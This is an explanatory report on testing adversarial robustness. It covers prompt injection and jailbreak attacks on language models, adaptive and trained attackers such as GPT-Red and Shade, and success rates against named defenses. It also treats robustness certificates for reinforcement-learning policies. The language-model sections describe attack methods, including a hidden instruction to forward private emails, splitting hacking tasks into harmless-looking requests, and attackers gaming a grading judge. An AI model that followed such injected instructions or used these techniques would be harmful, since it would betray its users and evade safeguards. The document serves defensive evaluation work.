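The headline should present the score as an upper bound. For a hypothetical robot, it might read: "The worst-case return is at most 2,150, with a standard error of 20 over 1,000 new episodes. We trained 60 adversaries with three algorithms for 5 million steps each. They found planted weaknesses of up to four moves but missed those of five moves."

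## How is the test applied to language models?

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an assistant summarizing an inbox might follow a hidden instruction to forward private messages to the attacker.

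The frozen policy is a released model together with its safeguards, which may include hidden instructions from the developer, filters that screen text, and rules that pass suspicious requests to another model. The adversary is a program that searches for effective wording, or a second language model that learns to write attacks by reinforcement learning. Each attempt is an episode, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If the policy scores 1 for resisting and 0 for failing, then

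attacked return = 1 − attack success rate

so the highest success rate any adversary achieves is a lower bound on what the strongest one could achieve. Papers report either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The scenario rate is usually much higher, and it grows with the number of attempts.

The adversary class is a set of rules about what text the attacker controls. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the rules for an attack model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It can query the target a limited number of times, and it often sees the target's full response and the probability of each word. Attacks that break the rules fail automatic checks and earn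 no reward.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Researchers have often tested their defenses only against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack that ignores how the defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defenses with attacks adapted to each, as others had done earlier for image classifiers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

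The trained attacker is a language model that gets five tries per session and sees the target's response and a score after each. It plays 32 sessions per target, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights toward the sessions that scored best. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized protective instruction, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on harmful requests. It also succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ, which trains the model on injection examples, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether a piece of text distracts a second model from a secret task.

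The other eight defenses faced a search attacker that does no training. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades them from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The reported attack success rate there against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%.

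The remaining seven defenses are built around an existing model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Four are attack detectors. MELON runs the task twice, the second time without the user's request, and looks for actions that occur in both runs. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
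|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a tester who used only that attack would have given the model a perfect score. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but Gemini then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Against MELON with the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with the paper and code.

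Nasr and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to attribute to chance across about 80 scenarios. It is unknown whether Spotlighting would also hinder a longer search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that more parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

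### People and trained attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacker tried, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

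OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. These scenarios and goals differed from those in its training. Unlike the 2025 search attacker, GPT-Red had been trained with reinforcement learning on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. It could also test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training and limited to a single attack, roughly matched the human attackers, and did better when it too could query the target.

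### Comparing attacks by computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three known jailbreak methods by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, because ten queries can take very different amounts of computation depending on the method. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. GCG needs the target's weights and uses gradients to choose a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to add to the request.

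Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. The study counts operations for the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. Each GCG step tries 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which the study counts as three more runs. At about 100 tokens per run, the 131 runs process about 13,100 tokens, and the target's reply adds about 250. A JailBroken step needs only the reply, so one GCG step takes over 50 times as much computation, excluding the judge.

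The study's operation totals are lower than its formula implies. One call to its judge should take at least 29 trillion operations, yet the study reports that JailBroken reached a 50% success rate on one model with an average of 9.2 trillion. Comparisons within the study are therefore safer to use than the absolute figures.

The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. It gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests, and the success rate after ten queries.

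| Attack | Qwen3-4B: computation | Qwen3-4B: success | SafeRL: computation | SafeRL: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 21.2 | 86% | 24.5 | 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 98% | 44.8 | 75% |
| GCG | Never reached half | 36% | 189.0 | 67% |

Under PAIR, the ordinary model was more robust at small budgets, but SafeRL was more robust by the time either model complied with half the requests. Under GCG, SafeRL did worse at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to its safety training, which used natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces strings unlike ordinary language. SafeRL's robustness also varied widely by topic, which its average doesn't show. With JailBroken, reaching 50% success took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

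The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Against one version of the model Tulu 3, JailBroken reached a 50% success rate with about half the computation PAIR needed, but after ten queries PAIR had the higher success rate (75% compared with 67%).

Measuring an attack by the computation it uses can make large models look safer than they are. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation in each step. The larger model was also somewhat more resistant, since GCG's success rate after ten queries was 73%, compared with 99% on the smaller one.

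None of these attacks adapts to the target's defenses or trains an attacker, and none makes more than ten queries. The count includes the compute used during the attack, while training-compute robustness, the measure proposed for Go, counts the compute used to train the adversary. Measuring the compute behind an attacker like GPT-Red would require both figures. Outsiders also can't apply the formula to a closed model if the developer keeps its size secret.

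### A small success rate over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5%, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^k

which is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 63% after 200. An agent that reads thousands of emails could meet that many attempts quickly.

Real results are usually lower than this formula gives. The table shows prompt injection results for Anthropic's Claude models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The last column applies the formula to the success rate per attempt.

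| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5, benchmark of competition attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% | 45% |

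One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario i has success rate pᵢ per attempt, the expected share of scenarios broken after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average success rate. Suppose one scenario in ten has a success rate of 5% and the rest have 0%. The average is still 0.5%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 10% of scenarios instead of 39%, and further attempts would hardly help.

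An attacker can become more successful by learning from its failures. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking language model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could see each result before trying again. It succeeded more often with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it was learning only within the session. Training can raise the success rate more abruptly. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against Data Sentinel scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and refined them rapidly, so its early attempts would have been a poor guide to its later success rate.

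Success rates per attempt also depend on what attackers do after they succeed. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, and 23.8% worked with the PromptGuard detector protecting it. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations of one that already worked, and the higher rate probably doesn't mean the detector helped them.

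### What developers report

In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an attacker made by the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. These are the results for models that reason before answering, without the filters that Anthropic adds specifically against prompt injection:

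| Model | First Shade: attempts | First Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. The first attacker's optimisation gap against it was at least 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the model resists every attempt.

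Gray Swan trained the first version of Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so none of the new models faced an adversary trained against it. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have exposed the weakness sooner. However, both versions of Shade had an advantage because they trained on the same 40 scenarios used to score them. Anthropic considers the stronger version a useful stress test, but easier for attackers than real conditions, where they rarely know the exact set-up and repeated attempts risk detection.

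The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe another model, because a filter for cybersecurity risks redirected 95% of the answered requests in the first test, and about 64% of requests in the second, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests in the second test without a successful attack, but the filter had not redirected these requests, so they may have contained weaker attacks. With the injection filters switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.8% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

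To test resistance to jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Anthropic uses an attacker that is instructed, not specially trained. It can call the target up to 400 times and can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal. Against this attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those that come from the user). If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts would still be 4.9%. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% measures robustness to an adversary used in training. A new attacker trained against the finished model could succeed much more often. OpenAI has used trained attackers for some time. In December 2025, it described one that had learned by reinforcement learning to attack a browser agent.

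Not all developers report results for repeated attempts. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave injection results at several attempt counts, up to 200. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5, but a single score can't show whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

### What differs from games

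In a small poker game, a computer can calculate exactly how far an adversary falls short of the best possible attack. Testers can't do this for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. A tester can plant a weakness in a copy of the model to check whether the attacker finds it, but can't work out the best possible attack on the original.

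The rules of a game also limit what an opponent may do, but an attacker on a language model can use any language, invent a story or spread a request over several conversations. New product features add new places to hide instructions. A test covers only the forms of attack its designers allowed for. One that examines a single conversation at a time would miss what contractors did when they attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. They split some hacking tasks into harmless-looking requests and, in four sessions, had a weaker model help produce a working exploit.

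Judging whether an attack on a language model succeeded introduces a source of error that games don't have. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, though even such checks sometimes failed in the competition, and people had to settle appeals. Jailbreak tests usually rely on a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. If that judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail in 39% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The measured attack success rate is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true rate. Missed violations make the model look safer than it is.

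An attacker trained on a judge's score is also rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes. In one experiment on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' attacker earned high scores by exploiting language models' tendency to repeat text, so the scores were not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used a judge that grades harm from 0 to 5, and counted only grades of 4 or 5 as successes. This excludes many vague or incoherent answers that a yes-or-no judge might count, while the lower grades still reward partial progress during the search. The grades still come from a language model, so systematic errors remain possible.

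Finally, developers replace models within months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 system card. Each release is a new frozen policy, so it needs new adversaries, but rerunning old attacks takes much less effort. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests on GPT-6 Astra and also carried out new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

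Old attacks are informative mainly when they succeed. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 jailbreaks they had found on an open OpenAI model and tried them unchanged on closed models. The jailbreaks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7. Claude may be more robust, or it may have different weaknesses from the open model. The transformer Go program also looked robust until researchers retrained the old adversary against it.

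## How does the test compare with other ways of measuring robustness?

The policy's return against a newly trained adversary is an upper bound on its worst-case return, but the test doesn't show how far the worst case is below that bound. Other methods need less compute, cover different adversaries or give a lower bound. In the table, "too high" means that a method's estimate is at or above the worst-case return, apart from sampling error.

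| Method | Which way the figure errs | Cost | Adversaries covered | Does it scale? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh adversary | Too high | Under an hour of processor time to thousands of GPU-days | Any in the class that the search can find | Yes, but with an unknown gap | Finding out how badly a policy can do |
| Exact best response | Exact | Seconds in mid-sized games | The whole class | No | Small games, and checking learned adversaries |
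| Fixed attack suite | Too high | Episodes only | The attacks on the list | Yes | Comparing versions of one policy |
| Random noise | Too high, often by a lot | Episodes only | None that aims to do harm | Yes | Ordinary sensor error |
| Changed environment | Lowest result too high; average can err either way | Episodes for each setting | The settings tried | Poorly with many parameters | Differences between a simulator and the real machine |
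| Head-to-head matches | Lowest result too high; a rating is not a bound | Low once opponents exist | The opponents in the pool | Yes | Predicting results against a known field |
| Human testers | Too high | Paid hours, so small samples | Whatever people think of | Poorly | New kinds of attack, and judging whether a failure matters |
| Certificate | Too low | Thousands of episodes, or bounds at every step | The whole class | Poorly with long episodes | A guaranteed minimum |

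### Fixed attacks and random noise

A fixed attack suite runs the frozen policy against a list of ready-made attacks, so other laboratories can easily repeat the test. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested six agents that landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated highway. They paired each agent with every combination of four attack conditions and eight defense conditions, and ran each of the 192 resulting setups for 600 episodes at perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05. One attack condition was no attack, and the other three used the policy's gradients to alter the current observation. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes ten smaller ones, and JSMA changes only the most influential readings.

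The score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation size, divided by the same area without an attack, so 1 means no loss. These are some of the scores without a defense:

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, deep Q-learning | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Spacecraft, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Spacecraft, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

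FGSM reduced the SAC agent's return by 3% and PGD reduced it by 41%, so a tester who used only FGSM would overestimate the agent's robustness. The PPO spacecraft agent did better under attack than without one. These attacks push a policy away from the actions it prefers, which can help if the policy is poor, as this one was. An adversary trained to lower the return could have avoided raising the score by doing nothing, which would have left it at 1.

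The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defense reported, including two defenses that cut the SAC driver's score to below 0.33. A policy that ignores its observations would produce this pattern because false observations couldn't affect it, but it would be unfit to drive.

The score also averages over perturbation sizes, including zero, so it does not bound the worst case at any one size. As a defense, averaging the last three observations raised the SAC spacecraft agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but the attack used only the policy's gradients and did not account for the averaging. An attack adapted to the defense might do more damage. A fixed suite is most useful for comparing versions of the same policy, since a lower score on the same attacks shows that something has become worse.

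Random noise is usually a much weaker attack than a trained adversary. Suppose a decision depends equally on d readings, each of which can shift by ε. An adversary can shift them all in the harmful direction, for an effect proportional to dε. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their typical effect is proportional to √d·ε. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the adversary's effect is 84 times as large. Noise is the right test for ordinary sensor error, because that error isn't chosen to cause harm.

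### Changed environments

Researchers also run frozen policies in simulators with altered masses, friction or other parameters, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their robots. The lowest return over the settings tried is an upper bound on the worst-case return over the whole range. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and six give a million, so a full grid becomes impractical.

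Testing a policy in changed environments, such as on floors with different friction, measures a different kind of robustness from testing it against an adversary that acts at every step. Friction usually stays the same throughout an episode, so a robot that copes with every friction setting may still fall after a well-timed push. An adversary that can only alter motor commands can't make the floor slippery. Changed environments are the better choice when the main concern is that the simulator differs from the real robot.

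### Matches against programs and people

Ratings summarize many matches in one number per player. In the Elo system, used in chess, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. This works badly when strategies beat each other in a circle. Take three players, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three have the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest in matches whose result is certain. If eight more scissors players join the pool, the rock player gets the highest rating, but still loses every game to paper.

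Timbers and colleagues show that a match can reveal little about an agent's worst case. In Leduc poker, an almost unexploitable strategy won 0.72 per game from an agent trained with A2C. A best response would have won 2.39, so the match exposed only 30% of the weakness. The A2C agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random. A strategy designed to be hard to exploit isn't designed to exploit others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an even mix of the three moves only breaks even against a player who always plays rock.

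Ordinary opponents may also never reach the situations where a policy fails. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a policy trained to imitate expert players can match the experts perfectly in every situation the experts reach and still be highly exploitable, because an opponent can steer the game to situations missing from the training examples.

Matches and worst-case measures often agree. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods both ways and found a similar overall pattern. Matches are better for predicting who will win against a known field of opponents. A policy's lowest match result is also an upper bound on its worst-case return. For example, the undefended KataGo beat the version with nine rounds of defensive training, and that result bounds the defended version's worst-case return.

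The same is true of a human opponent who plays by the rules. People's time costs money, so samples are usually small, and a tired or careless tester may miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find. People are most useful for trying kinds of attack that an automated search left out, but they can also judge whether a failure matters. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiment, human players would have removed the dead stones at the end and awarded the game to the program that lost to the adversary.

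### When every player can be beaten

Exploitability does little to distinguish strong players of chess or Go from weak ones. Both sides see the whole board, and a deterministic player always gives the same reply in the same position, so an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it and win every game. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly the better player.

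They reply that the effort needed to find a winning line still differs between policies. In their Go experiment, the adversary took significantly longer to find an exploit when the frozen program searched more before each move. Tseng and colleagues proposed training-compute robustness as a measure of this effort. For such games, the effort a successful attack takes is therefore more informative than exploitability.

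In poker, exploitability distinguishes players much better, because hidden cards and random play usually keep a best response from winning every hand. In a small game, calculating the best response exactly is also much faster than training an adversary. Timbers and colleagues needed 30 microseconds for an exact best response in Leduc poker and 150 seconds for a learned one.

### Bounding a single decision

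A certificate is a proof that no adversary in the class can push the policy's return below a stated value. The simplest methods start with one decision and give the network a range for each reading instead of a single value. For every number inside the network, they then calculate a range that is certain to contain all the values that number could take.

A neural network computes many weighted sums of the form z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the smallest possible sum uses the lower end wherever the weight is positive and the upper end wherever it is negative:

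z_min = b + Σ (over wᵢ > 0) wᵢlᵢ + Σ (over wᵢ < 0) wᵢuᵢ

Swapping the ends gives the largest possible sum. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, so the tester does the same to both ends of the range. Repeating these steps for each layer gives interval bounds on the network's output.

Suppose a car's network has one reading, x = 1, which an adversary may shift by 0.2 either way. Two internal units compute h₁ = 2x − 1 and h₂ = x, and the car brakes if h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 is positive. With x between 0.8 and 1.2, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval for h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 is therefore −0.1 to 1.1, so the method can't guarantee that the car will brake.

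In fact it always brakes, because the expression simplifies to x − 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The interval is too wide because the lowest h₁ requires x = 0.8 and the highest h₂ requires x = 1.2, and x can't be both at once. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. Tighter methods, like those in the auto_LiRPA software that Andam and colleagues use, keep track of how the units depend on the same inputs.

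Another method treats the network as a black box. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, add random noise to an observation many times and average the network's predicted return for each action. Averaging keeps the predictions from changing abruptly, so a clear lead for one action guarantees that it stays on top under small perturbations. If predictions can range from V_min to V_max and the best two actions average Q₁ and Q₂, the choice cannot change for any perturbation of total size up to

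r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). If σ is 0.1, the range is 0 to 10, and the averages are 8 and 6, then r is about 0.03.

### Why safe actions do not add up to a safe return

If the adversary can't change any action the policy takes in an undisturbed episode, the episode and its return stay the same. But one changed action can lead to states for which nobody has calculated bounds. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that a guarantee built this way can then become useless or impractical to compute. Such a guarantee also treats all steps alike, though a player of the video game Pong can safely make mistakes while the ball is far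 from the paddle.

Wu and colleagues handle changed actions by searching through the possible consequences, but the work can grow very quickly with the number of steps. If the adversary can choose between two actions at each step, there are about a million possible sequences over 20 steps and about 10³⁰ over 100.

Robots with continuous motor commands need a different approach, since almost any change in an observation changes the command slightly. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues proposed a bound in 2020 that limits the loss of return based on the largest change in action probabilities. Andam and colleagues found an error in its constant. Their corrected factor is 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)², which they multiply by the average change over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. With γ = 0.99 the correction hardly changes the factor, so the bound is still uninformative unless the average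 change is tiny.

Bounding the network's predicted return is also not enough, because the prediction may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method, which they say guarantees only the predicted return and not the reward the agent actually earns.

### Certifying the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the total return directly, without guaranteeing any single action. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in testing and in use. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far, but its perturbations δₜ share one limit B for the whole episode:

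√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Suppose the smoothed policy wins with probability p when there is no adversary. Then against any adversary within the limit it wins with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The noise makes the guarantee possible because it already produces shifts like the adversary's, so what happens under attack overlaps with what happens without an attack. A policy that normally wins 90% of games is guaranteed to win at least 78% if B is half of σ, 61% if B equals σ, and 24% if B is twice σ.

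The difficult part of the proof is covering adversaries that choose later perturbations based on earlier noise, because the combined effect is then no longer a simple shift of a bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that reacting to the noise can't push the probability below this bound. In the worst case, the adversary uses its entire limit to change one reading in the first observation.

For returns with more than two possible values, the formula applies to the probability of reaching each level. Suppose a policy can score 0, 50 or 100 points, and it reaches at least 50 in 95% of episodes and 100 in 80%. Its average return is 50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.80 = 87.5. When B equals σ, the guaranteed probabilities are 74% and 44%, so the certified return is about 59.

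The tester must estimate the original probabilities by running the policy. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard margin of error for such a curve is about 1.4 percentage points. The tester subtracts this margin from the estimates before applying the formula, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest average return more directly. It finds the lowest average return among all probability distributions over episodes that are close enough to the undisturbed one. These distributions include every one the adversary can cause and usually others, so the result is a valid lower bound. The method uses 1,000 episodes to set the parameters of the calculation and 10,000 new ones to compute the certificate with 99% confidence. The certificates were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues at larger perturbation limits,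 and each took a few hundredths of a second to compute. The method can also cover adversaries that change a limited number of actions.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to a measure that penalizes returns for varying:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

The researchers found that training policies to avoid risk usually raised the certificates, up to a point. In a machine-maintenance task, cautious policies repaired the machine earlier, so misreading its condition was less likely to change the decision. Very cautious policies repaired it too often, and their certificates fell.

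Their derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof suggests that the same bounds hold against adversaries that act throughout the episode. Without this step, the certificate would cover a much smaller class of adversaries.

### What limits certificates

A certificate from policy smoothing applies to the policy with noise added, not to the original. More noise makes the guarantee decline more slowly as B grows, but too much lowers the ordinary return.

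Long episodes are a bigger problem. If an adversary may shift each of four readings by 0.05 at each of 200 steps, its total perturbation can reach 0.05 × √800, or about 1.41. With noise of σ = 0.2, the ratio B/σ is about 7, and the formula gives a guaranteed success rate of practically zero for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for Pong when the game ended after one point, typically about 100 steps, but found that the certificates did not scale to full games.

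Certificates are better when an application needs a guaranteed minimum performance and its episodes are short enough for a certificate to provide one. For a walking robot whose sensors may all be wrong at every step, training a new adversary will usually be more informative.

### Combining a certificate with an attack

A certificate and a fresh adversary bound the same quantity from opposite sides. If a policy has a certificate of 40 and an attacked return of 65, then

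40 ≤ J*(π) ≤ 65

apart from sampling error. The width of 25 shows how much is unknown. It is the sum of the optimisation gap and the amount by which the certificate is too low, so neither can exceed 25. If the application needs a worst-case return of at least 35, the policy passes, and if it needs 70, the policy fails. If it needs 50, the tester has to find a stronger adversary or a better certificate.

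The certified minimum and the attacked return must describe the same frozen policy and the same adversary class. If the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.1 but the adversary used shifts of up to 0.2, the attacked return could be 30, below the certified minimum of 40, without either figure being wrong. A certificate for shifts of up to 0.2 still gives a valid, though lower, minimum for an adversary limited to shifts of 0.1.

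To match a policy-smoothing certificate, the tester should train the adversary against the noisy policy and give the adversary the same limit on total perturbation over the episode. The adversary also needs to observe how much of that limit remains, since this affects what it can do next. It must not see the current noise before choosing its perturbation, because the proof doesn't cover that case.

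Kumar and colleagues plotted certificates and attacked returns for the same smoothed policies. Under attack, the policies did significantly better than their certificates guaranteed, and the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were too low or the attack too weak. They proved that the certificate formula can't be improved in general, because in some environments an adversary can reduce the return to exactly the certified value. The worst case in Pong could still be much higher than its certificate. Their attack adapted a method for image classifiers instead of training an adversary, so a newly trained adversary might lower the attacked returns and bring them closer to the certificates.

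The two kinds of bound can also show which of two policies is more robust, even when both intervals are wide. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and in one-point Pong, the smoothed policies' certified lower bounds on return were higher than the returns of ordinary policies under attack. The smoothed policies therefore had the higher worst-case return for that adversary class, even if stronger attacks exist.
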